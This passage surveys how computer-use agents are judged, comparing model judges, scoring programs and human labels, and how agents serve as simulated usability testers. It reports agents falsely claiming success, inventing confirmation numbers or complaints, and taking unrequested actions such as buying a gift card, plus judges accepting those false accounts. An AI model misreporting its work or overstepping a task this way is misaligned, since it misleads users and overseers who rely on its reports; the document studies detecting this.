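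GPT-4V agreed with human judges on 90.6% of Android runs and with the benchmark's scoring programs on 80.6% of WebArena runs. The agent completed only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the programs about 85% of the time, more often than GPT-4V did.

Pan and colleagues also tried using two models. One described the screenshot, and GPT-4 then judged the run from the description, which gave 82.1% agreement on WebArena. They did not tell the first model what the task was, because knowing it made the model more likely to describe things that were not on the page.

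The last screenshot often doesn't show something important, such as a filter the agent set three pages earlier. *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a judge that receives the agent's screenshots and final answer, but not its list of actions. Three people labeled 300 runs, and GPT-4V then judged the same runs with different numbers of screenshots.

| Screenshots given to GPT-4V | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
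|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The three people's kappa was also 0.70 before they discussed their labels. The judges somewhat favored their own models. This was clearest with Claude 3 Opus, which put its own success rate at 61.6%, while GPT-4V put it at 52.8%. Researchers still use this judge with a newer model. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots and the agent's answer.

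These results did not hold for harder tasks. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people label the runs of six agents. The WebVoyager judge's verdicts matched these labels on only 73.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini. It often marked runs as successful when the agent's final answer falsely reported success. The judge also had trouble with long runs. Runs in the original test had at most 15 steps, but OpenAI's Operator often produced over 100 screenshots, too many for the judge to examine properly.

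WebJudge works in three steps. A model first lists the key requirements of the task. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the system keeps the screenshots that score above a threshold. Finally, a model uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because that answer may be false.

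| Judge | Screenshots | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini | On Operator's runs, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' | Last one | 79.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager | All | 73.9% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | Most relevant | 83.6% | 85.7% | 83.7% |

WebJudge with o4-mini also reached 82.0% precision on the runs from AgentRewardBench, well above the earlier limit of 70% and close to the programs' 83.8%. It did so partly by being strict, putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, compared with the experts' 55.1%. The programs' estimate was slightly lower than WebJudge's.

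### A booking task, step by step

A single set of key screenshots can still leave out the evidence for one requirement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore select screenshots separately for each requirement. Their system, the Universal Verifier, reports both a process score for how well the agent worked under the circumstances and a yes-or-no outcome for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

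Suppose the task is "Book a table for two at Rosa's on Friday at 7 p.m., or at 8 if 7 is full, and tell me the confirmation number." The verifier goes through ten steps:

1. A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes a rubric of separate criteria with points for each.
2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion. The page of available times is relevant to the criteria about 7 and 8 p.m., and the confirmation page to the one about the number.
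3. The system keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion and prefers later ones when ratings tie.
4. A model writes down what these screenshots show, for example that the 7 p.m. button is gray.
5. It removes conditional criteria that do not apply. If 7 p.m. is full, the agent loses nothing for not booking it.
6. It checks the rubric's other assumptions against the screenshots, such as whether the restaurant takes online bookings. The run also gets a first score based only on the agent's text.
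7. The model scores the run again with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim.
8. It looks for unrequested actions with real consequences and adds a criterion for any that the rubric did not cover.
9. It decides the outcome.
10. It lists the failures and the step at which each one happened.

To reduce random variation, a team can repeat steps 7 to 9 and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

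The process score counts only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned / points available

In this example, the rubric gives 2 points for finding the right restaurant, 2 for choosing Friday and two people, 4 for booking the right time and 2 for reporting the number. The table shows how five runs would score.

| What happens | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 is full. The agent books 8 and reports the number. | 10/10 = 1.0 | Success |
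| 7 is free, but the agent books 8 and reports the number. | 6/10 = 0.6 | Failure |
| 7 is full. The site requires a login for 8, and the agent has no account and reports this. | 10/10 = 1.0 | Failure |
| 7 is full. The agent selects 8, never presses "Confirm" and invents a number. | 4/10 = 0.4 | Failure |
| 7 is full. The agent books 8 and reports the number, but also buys a gift card, which adds a 2-point criterion. | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | Failure |

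Suppose an agent is told to book a table for 7 p.m., or for 8 if 7 is taken. If it books 8, the confirmation page looks the same whether or not 7 was free, so a judge with only the last screenshot cannot tell whether the agent followed the instruction. The judge also has to report whether the agent acted correctly separately from whether the user got a table. If the site requires a login the agent doesn't have, the agent can stop there without having made a mistake, but the user has no table. A restaurant testing its own website would be particularly interested in that run, because the obstacle is on the site.

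The rubric needs as much care as the scoring. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of the verifier's gains in kappa during development. Early rubrics included requirements that nobody had stated. For a task to find a live music event and songs by its artists, the rubric also required ticket information and web links. Other rubrics deducted points several times for a single mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It should lose points for the wrong name, but not again for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth. When a model wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it also tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

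Even a good rubric leaves room for disagreement about what counts as completing a task. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who wants a restaurant table doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses, unless the task specifies one. An expert on their team reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had judged successful and considered eight of them failures.

### How well the Universal Verifier matches people

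Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge on two sets of labeled runs, together called CUAVerifierBench. Their experts labeled 140 runs, and annotators from Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, labeled another 106. All the runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B. The **false negative rate** is the share of true successes that the judge marks as failures.

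| Judge and model | Internal set: kappa | False positives | False negatives | Browserbase set: kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
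| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Upgrading the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 sharply cut its false positives on both sets, but the judge also marked more successful runs as failures. The same upgrade lowered WebJudge's kappa on the internal set. Putting a newer model into an old judge may therefore replace one kind of error with another. The Universal Verifier, also using GPT-5.2, did better overall, so much of the improvement comes from its design. It still marks almost a third of successful runs as failures, so it is safer for finding broken pages than for estimating a success rate without correction.

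The two kappas probably overstate somewhat how well the verifier agrees with people. The designer refined the verifier over 32 experiments measured against the internal set, so the 0.64 is not a result on new data. On the Browserbase set, annotators judged each run first without the verifier's verdict and again after reading its reasoning. Their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The table's false negative rate of 31% is close to the 35% in the second round and far from the 62% in the first, so the table's kappa of 0.58 for this set probably reflects the revised verdicts. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57 in the first round, so the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other seems to hold only after they have read its reasoning.

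Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The annotators revised 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had passed an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because it had set all the right filters, then learned that a cheaper car was visible in the results. But a detailed explanation can persuade people as well as judges, and the experiment cannot separate correction from persuasion.

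The choice of judge can change how capable agents appear. On the WebVoyager tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's usual judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

The more careful method also needs more model calls. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65, though most can run at the same time and a small model can rate the screenshots. The system contains about 2,000 lines of prompts. When Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite these from scratch, it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, mostly through small adjustments.

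### Agreement bias

Judges often pass a run because they accept the agent's account of it. In one case from Lù and colleagues, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. Another agent was supposed to open a product in the second row but opened the second product in the first row. It said the product was in the second row, and a judge without the screenshot accepted this.

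In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency to approve what the agent did **agreement bias**. They tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web, desktop and robot tasks, using at least 28 prompt designs. Some judges caught only half of the failures. The bias was worse when judges had to choose between success and failure than when they had finer options. It also appeared when the agent and judge ran on different models, so judges favoring their own model family cannot explain it. Longer reasoning did not remove the bias, and neither did majority voting, because most votes shared it.

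The models often knew what a correct run should look like but did not use this knowledge once they saw what the agent had done. The remedy, **self-grounded verification**, therefore splits the judgment in two:

1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, but not the agent's actions. It describes what a good solution would involve.
2. The same model receives the full run together with its own description and judges the run against it.

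For the task "add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart", the first step might produce a note that the agent should sort the cases by price and check that each one is not transparent. The judge can then compare the run with this note, not only with the agent's explanation. The Universal Verifier likewise writes its rubric before looking at the run.

The method improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. When a judge using the method supervised an agent as it worked on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve pictures, the agent could go back and correct itself, and its completion rate rose by 9 percentage points.

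Andrade and colleagues measured these gains against the benchmarks' programs rather than new human labels. They first repaired faulty VisualWebArena programs, and the repaired versions agreed almost perfectly with human labels from another study. The remedy resembles asking a judge to answer a question before marking other people's answers, a step that lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in Zou and colleagues' tests on pictures. Describing what to look for may be safer than giving a single answer, because it leaves room for solutions the judge did not think of.

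### When screenshots lower agreement

More visual evidence doesn't always help, though it should if judges are too ready to believe the agent's text. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) let people submit their own web tasks, run two agents on each and vote for the better one or a tie. GPT-4o then judged 25 of these comparisons from the agents' written records, from animated images of their screens, or from both.

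| What GPT-4o received | Agreement with the original votes |
|---|---|
| Written record only | 79% |
| Written record and animations | 68% |
| Animations only | 48% |

The written record lists the agent's goals and actions in order, whereas a judge shown an animation must work out what changed and why from many frames. The frame that matters is also harder to find in a long series of images, as happened when the WebVoyager judge assessed Operator's runs. Lù and colleagues found a smaller effect with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with a text outline of the page's structure, and 62.1% with both, so the outline seems to have interfered with its use of the screenshot.

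The evidence from BrowserArena is weak, however. With 25 tasks, the 11-point gap between the top two rows is about three tasks. A majority of new annotators agreed with the original votes on only 63.2% of tasks, less often than GPT-4o did with both kinds of input. They agreed on every task once the researchers removed ties. The original voters had also read the written records, so an agent's misleading claim could have influenced both them and the judge.

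The gains from WebJudge and the Universal Verifier suggest choosing a few relevant screenshots for the judge that decides whether a task is complete. Removing screenshots altogether would be a poor solution, because the judge could no longer catch an agent that misreads the screen.

### Judging every step

A verdict on the whole run does not show where the agent had trouble. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides each of 305 desktop tasks into subgoals, about nine per task, that the agent has to complete in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours producing over 67,000 labels. For every step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

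GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the same runs, receiving all of a run's screenshots in one request. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the "yes" and "no" labels equally. The human figures come from comparing two people's independent labels of the runs.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
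| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was also nearly as accurate as people at identifying whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run (94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6%). It was much worse at recognizing that a subgoal was impossible. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. Turning off the judge's reasoning raised its rate to 9.7%.

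Wang and colleagues suggest that it can be hard to tell an impossible subgoal from one the agent has not yet worked out how to reach, for example because the option it needs is hidden in a submenu. This difficulty matters when testing designs, because a broken "Pay" button makes a subgoal impossible. A judge that treats every subgoal as achievable may record a fault in the page as the agent's failure.

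Labels for each step can also reveal problems in successful runs that a pass-or-fail grade on the final result would miss. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250 with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $15 and judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly, so a cheaper judge may be good enough for a team that only needs to know whether the agent completed the task.

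### Judges and programs in 2026

More recent comparisons no longer consistently favor one kind of verifier. In *Back to Basics* (October 2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues built 65 connected websites and graded ten agents in two ways. Programs checked the server's log of each agent's actions, while a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the same log, a rubric and the screenshots. A person who had seen neither verdict then checked 120 runs, including a large share of those on which the two methods disagreed.

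| Verdicts | All runs | Runs checked | Judge right | Programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the programs pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

When only the judge passed a run, the person agreed with it in 34 of 36 cases, so most of these runs were valid solutions that the programs had missed. When only the programs passed a run, the person agreed with them in 19 of 24 cases. In these disagreements, both verifiers were too strict more often than too lenient. When the cases are weighted to represent all the runs, the judge was right in 92.2% and the programs in 88.9%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this difference does not establish that the judge is better.

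In *OpenComputer* (2026), checking programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. The programs could read the exact state of an application, but the judge sometimes saw only part of a terminal window and guessed the rest. *WindowsWorld* (2026) describes similar errors. Its judge had a kappa of 0.87 with people on intermediate checkpoints, but it sometimes passed an action whose real result was hidden behind another window, or failed one whose result had disappeared when the agent switched windows. The judge in Pham-Dinh and colleagues' study also had the server log, which could supply information missing from the screen. This may explain much of the difference in results.

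How well each verifier works also depends on who builds it. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatically generated programs agreed with experts on only 82.5% of 160 runs. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people reviewed 480 runs that a judge had accepted and found 475 complete successes and five partial ones. Of 480 runs the judge had rejected, 25 were complete successes.

A shop can use a program to look up whether an order exists and a judge to check things that are harder to write as rules, such as whether the socks match the customer's description. Giving the judge the order record as well would keep it from relying on a confirmation page alone.

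People can then review the runs on which the program and the judge disagree, which would be 268 of 3,759 (7%) in Pham-Dinh and colleagues' data. This review would miss mistakes that both verifiers make. The person who checked 30 of the runs that both had failed passed three of them. Because runs that both fail are so common, such mistakes account for about three-quarters of the judge's estimated errors. The review should therefore also include a random sample of runs on which the verifiers agree, especially those that both failed.

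## Having an agent use an interface as a test participant

A design team can give an agent a task, such as buying socks from a shop's site, let it use the site, and collect its comments or a score, as it would with a person in a usability test. The aim is to learn what made the purchase difficult, whereas a verifier checks only whether the agent completed it. Unlike a rating of a static design, this kind of test can reveal a button that does nothing or an error that appears only after the customer submits a form.

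### The loop of looking and acting

An agent operates a website by repeating a short cycle. In the study by Gao and colleagues, each session went as follows:

1. The harness, the program that connects the model to the computer, takes a screenshot.
2. The model receives its instructions, the five most recent screenshots and a text record of the session.
3. It describes the screen, plans its next move and names one action, such as a click or some text to type.
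4. The harness performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard.
5. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model chooses to stop or has taken 50 steps.
6. The model reviews the session, lists the problems it found and gives the site a usability score.

The model had to list the site's most important user goals itself and work through at least three of them, filling in forms with made-up data.

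Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write each step of such a cycle as

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

Here *T* is the task, *s*ₜ is the current state of the page, *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁ are the actions so far, and π is the model's way of choosing the next action, *a*ₜ. An action consists of a page element, an operation and, if needed, a value. To search for socks, for example, the agent chooses the search box, the operation "type" and the value "wool socks".

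The history of a session soon becomes too long to send to the model in full. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V in Wonderland*, had the model update a short written summary after every step and gave it only that summary and the new screen. The model loses anything the summary leaves out, so an agent may return to an earlier page to look up a delivery price again, and a tester could mistake this for a fault in the page.

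### Screenshots, page code and accessibility trees

Some agents receive text instead of a screenshot, or both. The text may come from the **accessibility tree**, an outline of the page that the browser produces for screen readers. It lists the buttons, links and fields with their names and current states, for example "button, Pay now, disabled". The text may also be the page's HTML code, usually shortened.

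| Input | Advantage | What a usability test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Shows size, color, layout and pictures | Little that is visible, but the agent can misclick |
| Accessibility tree | Short; lets the agent select a button by name | Most visual problems |
| Simplified HTML | Keeps text, links and form contents | Most visual problems, and anything the simplifying program removes |

Full HTML can be very long. One page in Zheng and colleagues' study had 423 elements, and its HTML took up 186,490 tokens (the units in which models process input), while its screenshot took up 1,445.

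An agent's input determines which faults it can find. In the shop's first test, the agent got stuck because an error message was below the visible part of the screen. With the accessibility tree, it could have read the message and completed the order, and the shop would have missed the problem. An icon with no name in the tree may stop an agent that relies on the tree, even though a sighted customer would recognize the icon. The missing name is still a fault for customers who use screen readers.

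### Early agents and the problem of where to click

The first agents built on GPT-4V could often choose the right action but not find the on-screen element it applied to. Zheng and colleagues' agent, SeeAct, described its next action in words, and a second step had to find the matching element on the page. When people did this second step by hand, GPT-4V completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, compared with 13.3% for text-only GPT-4.

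The researchers tried three automatic ways for the model to identify an on-screen element. It could describe the element's text and type for a program to look up, choose the element from a list, or pick a numbered box drawn on the screenshot. Choosing from a list worked best, but the results were still 20–30% below those with human help. With numbered boxes, GPT-4V often described the right button but gave the wrong number.

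Yan and colleagues found a similar gap on iPhone screens with their agent, MM-Navigator. GPT-4V described a suitable action for 90.9% of instructions but picked the right place to tap for only 74.5% of a second set. It was poor at estimating coordinates, so the researchers put numbered tags on the screen for it to choose from. It sometimes failed because the right button had no tag.

Newer agents no longer need such help. Gao and colleagues' agents worked from plain screenshots and controlled the mouse directly. Completion rates have also risen. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, an agent running on GPT-5 completed 71% of the WebVoyager tasks, even when judged by their strict verifier. Those tasks differ from SeeAct's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Greater skill has a drawback for usability testing, because an agent that can work around a bad design may not report it.

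### How a simulated usability test works

SimUser, a system from 2024, tests an app at the prototype stage by having one language model play the user and another play the app. The app model describes each screen in neutral terms, such as "icon looks like a heart" where a designer might say "heart rate". The user model, which is given a persona, predicts the next screen, reads its description, chooses an action and comments on how the result differs from the prediction. SimUser uses two models because a single model kept confusing the roles.

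The researchers compared SimUser with 24 students and 24 older adults who tried two versions of a smartwatch sports app. Overall, SimUser matched 80% of what people had said and done. The share ranged from 100% of comments about the first version's navigation to 36% of students' comments about how to operate the second. Extra comments do not lower this score, and about 45% of SimUser's feedback matched nothing from the participants. Some of the extra feedback was useful, such as a request for emergency help from a simulated user with high blood pressure.

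Since a model also plays the app, SimUser cannot show whether the finished product works. UXAgent instead operates real websites in a Chrome browser. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UXAGENT*, introduced it in a short paper, and a longer paper of the same name, *UXAGENT* (2025), describes the full system. A test has five stages:

1. **Personas.** The researcher writes one example and sets the mix of participants, such as 10% with low incomes. The system then writes as many personas as needed, using a randomly chosen earlier one as the example each time to keep them varied.
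2. **Task.** Every agent receives a goal. In the published test it was "buy a jacket".
3. **Live browsing.** The agent reads a simplified version of the page's HTML. It can click, type, submit a search, clear a field, go back or leave.
4. **Log.** The system records each action, the agent's stated reasons and the outcome. The researcher can replay the session in the browser.
5. **Interview.** The researcher chats with a model that has the agent's persona and memories. It can explain a choice, fill in a questionnaire or comment on a picture of a new design.

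While browsing, the agent runs two processes at once. A fast one reads the page, plans and acts, and a slower one reflects on the session. The slow process also produces unrelated thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Both processes use a shared memory, which ranks each entry by this score:

score = (*w*₁ × importance + *w*₂ × relevance + *w*₃ × recency) × *w*₄

Importance is how closely the entry relates to the agent's goal, relevance is how similar it is to the current situation, and recency falls exponentially with time. The weight *w*₄ depends on the type of entry. The fast process gives more weight to recency and the slow one to relevance.

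The developers ran 60 personas on a copy of an online shop, and 45 of them bought a jacket. The 60 personas took an average of about nine actions each. Each action took about eight seconds, so a typical session lasted little more than a minute.

UXAgent's simplified HTML leaves out pictures and layout, so its agents cannot notice an ugly photo or a button that is hard to see. The program that simplifies the page can also repair faults. For example, if a page shows a product's score only as stars, the developers can have the program add the word "Rating" to help the agent understand the number, but the agent then cannot report that the label was missing.

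### What UX researchers thought of UXAgent

UXAgent's developers asked five user experience (UX) researchers, with one to six years in the field, to analyze the 60 sessions as if they were running the study. The table shows their average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Aspect | Rating |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the interview | 4.8 |
| Helpfulness of outcomes and statistics | 4.6 |
| Helpfulness of the action log | 4.2 |
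| Insight | 3.6 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.6 |
| Overall helpfulness | 3.4 |
| Realism | 3.0 |

The researchers mainly valued UXAgent as a way to try out a study before running it with people. One said it was hard to find even five or ten participants for a pilot study. Another expected to revise and rerun studies more often because the simulation was quick. Trying out the study also showed that its plan counted participants' actions without recording enough about what those actions were.

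The researchers doubted that people would think in as much detail as the agents did, and they found the raw reasoning hard to read. They also worried about stereotypes, such as a model assuming that women shop more than men. The agents' average spending ranged from $16 to $75 across five income groups and was highest in the top group, but this could reflect what the model associates with income rather than what real customers would do.

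Researchers could also easily read too much into the data. One looked for a pattern among agents named Jake, although the system had assigned the names at random. Most of the researchers noticed that non-binary agents bought less often, and one suspected that the shop had too few unisex jackets. In the log, a non-binary agent searched for a unisex jacket, opened a page for a women's jacket and left without buying anything. *UXAGENT* treats this as proof, but a single session is only a reason to check the shop's stock.

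Lu and colleagues report that watching the recordings made the researchers trust the data more. The recordings show that the agent clicked the buttons, but not that a person would have done the same, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison. The interviews need similar caution, because the model may give a sensible reason for a click whether or not that reason led to it.

### Different obstacles for agents and people

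Training an agent to complete tasks rewards it for getting past a confusing menu, whether or not it finds the menu confusing. An agent can complete a 20-field form even when a customer may lose patience and give up after ten fields.

Giving an agent a persona doesn't necessarily make it a better test participant. In *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues found a tension between completing goals and playing a persona realistically, and they propose handling the two separately. Telling an agent that it has poor eyesight also doesn't change the screenshot it receives, which stays sharp unless someone blurs it.

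Agents also get stuck where people would not. Besides mistaking login checks for faults, Gao and colleagues' agents missed buttons because of the delay between taking a screenshot and clicking. A person would click again, but the agent may conclude the button is broken.

The scoring instructions in that study could make this worse, because under them the model treats repeated remarks such as "I need to wait for the page to load" as a red flag. This can expose a page that only appears to load, but it can also lower a site's score because the test computer is slow. A team can avoid some of these false alarms by giving the agent a working test account and allowing enough time for pages to load.

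### uxWeb, a set of websites with known defects

To train agents to notice bad design, Gao and colleagues needed websites they knew were worse than others. They built uxWeb, a collection of 2,586 working sites, starting from 137 well-known websites. A coding agent made eight copies of each from the site's name and a description of what it does. The researchers removed faulty copies, leaving 879.

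The coding agent then added defects to 388 of these copies, which produced 1,707 damaged versions. Each defect violated one of eight design principles but was meant to leave the site working. The examples below are invented for the sock shop.

| Principle | Example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The same button says "Basket" on one page and "Bag" on the next |
| Feedback | Nothing changes on screen after the customer adds socks to the cart |
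| Dialog | The order ends without a confirmation |
| Prevention | The quantity field accepts −3 |
| Control | The site adds gift wrapping without asking |
| Reversal | The customer can't remove an item from the cart |
| Memory | The customer has to remember a product code from an earlier page |
| Hierarchy | "Pay now" is smaller than the newsletter link |

To check the damage, three of the researchers inspected 47 sites without knowing which version of each was damaged. In 75% of cases, all three judged the damaged version less usable. The other cases leave some doubt about the labels, and an agent trained on those labels may learn to dislike harmless changes.

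uxWeb also includes the 510 comparisons by designers, whose agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.308. Each comparison showed two undamaged copies of the same website, which the designers could click through before choosing the more usable one. These pairs therefore test whether an agent can predict subtle and disputed preferences, while the damaged versions test whether it notices a deliberate fault.

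### Training with a margin

Nobody knows the correct usability score for any of these sites. An undamaged copy may have its own faults, so 100 could be too high, and a damaged copy still works, so 0 would be too low. Gao and colleagues therefore trained the agent only to keep a minimum distance, or margin, between the two copies' scores.

For each training site, they had the agent carry out up to 24 test sessions. They first removed poor sessions with a measure of how well the agent had explored the site:

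quality = share of unique screens × (1 − share of steps with no change) × (1 − share of clicks with no change)

If half the screens were unique, 30% of steps changed nothing and 20% of clicks changed nothing, the quality would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The researchers kept sessions with a quality of at least 0.07 and at least 30 steps. Only about 15% passed, though 0.07 is a low threshold. The filter may remove useful evidence, because a click that changes nothing can be a sign that the site lacks feedback.

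They then averaged the agent's scores for the undamaged version (*μ*ₚ) and the damaged version (*μ*_d). If the difference was smaller than the margin *m*, they set new target scores around the midpoint:

*μ*₀ = (*μ*ₚ + *μ*_d) / 2

target for the undamaged version = *μ*₀ + *m*/2

target for the damaged version = *μ*₀ − *m*/2

Suppose the averages are 62 and 58 and the margin is 15, the value used for the best agent. The midpoint is 60, so the targets are 67.5 and 52.5. If the averages were 80 and 50, their difference would already exceed the margin, so the targets would stay at 80 and 50.

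For each site, the session whose score came closest to the target became a training example, so the agent learned from its own exploration and reasoning. Across three models, this raised the main test measure by 22.6% on average, compared with 8.0% when the researchers used targets of 100 and 0.

### What scores of 0.632 and 0.607 mean

The test measure is the **area under the precision–recall curve**. To draw the curve, an evaluator treats every site scoring above a cutoff as "usable" and calculates precision (the share of these sites that are actually better ones) and recall (the share of all the better sites that are among them). Repeating this at lower cutoffs gives the other points on the curve, and the area under it summarizes the results across all cutoffs. The area is 1 if every better site scores above every worse one.

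Suppose two better sites score 80 and 60, and two worse ones score 70 and 40. With a cutoff of 80, the agent finds one of the two better sites and makes no mistakes, so precision is 1. It finds the second at a cutoff of 60, but by then it has also accepted one worse site, so precision is 2/3. One common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at these two points:

(1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

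On a large test set, random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of better sites. The test had four damaged versions for each undamaged one, so random scores would give about 0.2 if each site counted once. If sites were compared in pairs, each with one better and one worse site, they would give about 0.5. Gao and colleagues appear to have used pairs, because they describe an agent that scored about 0.38 as worse than chance.

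That agent was EvoCUA before training. After training, it scored 0.632 on sites with added defects and 0.607 on the designers' preferences. Chance is 0.5 for both, so the trained agent provides some information about usability, but its scores are far from perfect. Neither score is a percentage of correct choices.

Of the other untrained models, GPT-5-mini also did worse than chance on the added defects, while Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GUI-Owl-1.5 did only slightly better. Untrained models were close to guessing on the designers' preferences. One likely reason for the poor results on defects is that the prompt asked how likely an average user was to succeed with the site's main functions. The defects made these functions harder to use but were not meant to break them, so an agent that completed its tasks on both versions had little reason to prefer one.

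The trained EvoCUA beat the larger GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 by 18.1% in relative terms, or about 0.1 on the scale. The comparison did not include the leading commercial models, so one of them might do better without special training. EvoCUA also had the advantage of being trained on the same kinds of artificial defects that were in the test.

### Sorting an agent's complaints

A designer can't tell from a score what to fix, so the agent's individual complaints may be more useful. Gao and colleagues sorted these complaints by whether the problem exists on the site and whether the agent encountered it during its session.

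| | A person would have the problem | A person would not |
|---|---|---|
| The session shows it | Valid: 1 point | Partly valid: 0.5 points |
| The session does not show it | Not covered | Invalid, or invented: 0 points |

The empty case can occur if an agent correctly guesses that a site has a common fault. A team can treat such a complaint as a lead to check.

To sort a complaint, a tester first looks for the event in the screenshots and action log. If it is there, the tester repeats the same steps by hand, at normal speed and with a suitable account. The sock shop might sort four complaints like this:

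| Complaint | What the tester finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The address form gives no reason for rejecting my entry." | The message is off-screen, and a colleague misses it too | Valid |
| "The Pay button does not work." | The agent clicked just after the page had moved; the button works by hand | Partly valid |
| "The site blocks customers at login." | The agent had no account | Partly valid |
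| "The site never shows the delivery cost." | The cost is in three screenshots | Invented |

Some complaints are harder to classify as design flaws or agent mistakes. On the classifieds site Craigslist, Gao and colleagues' trained agent clicked "prev" to return to its search results and landed on another iPhone listing. It should have clicked the up arrow between "prev" and "next". The agent reported unreliable navigation, although the link had worked as designed. A person might easily make the same mistake, so a tester would need to watch a few people try it before dismissing the complaint. The agent also complained about having to scroll several times, which is normal on such a page.

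Three of the researchers sorted 251 complaints that EvoCUA made, before and after training, about ten copied websites and the ten real ones. Training raised the average points per complaint by 23.1%, with a smaller gain on the real sites. On those sites, the trained agent made more partly valid complaints than before, including some about login checks.

Ten partly valid complaints get the same average score as five valid and five invented ones (five points in total), but only the second group contains anything to fix, so teams should count each category separately. They should also have more than one person sort the complaints, since the three researchers' agreement was only 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha.

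A second model can help sort an agent's complaints. Touir, Ktata and Soui (2026), in *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, warn against agents that reason "I failed, therefore the UI is bad". In their system, a supervising model checks that the button or field in a complaint appears at the step cited, and that the agent acted in line with its persona and pursued its task without unexplained jumps. It then drops or downgrades weak complaints, or has the agent repeat the doubtful part of the session.

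They compared the results with expert reviews of 45 interface prototypes, using the international usability standard ISO 9241-110 and Jakob Nielsen's list of design rules.

| System | ISO precision | ISO recall | Nielsen precision | Nielsen recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| With supervisor | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With the supervisor, far fewer complaints were false alarms, and the system still found most of the problems the experts found. But the supervised version also grouped similar complaints and tested proposed repairs, so the checks may not account for the whole gain. The experts inspected the prototypes against written rules, so the figures measure agreement with experts rather than how often real users had trouble.

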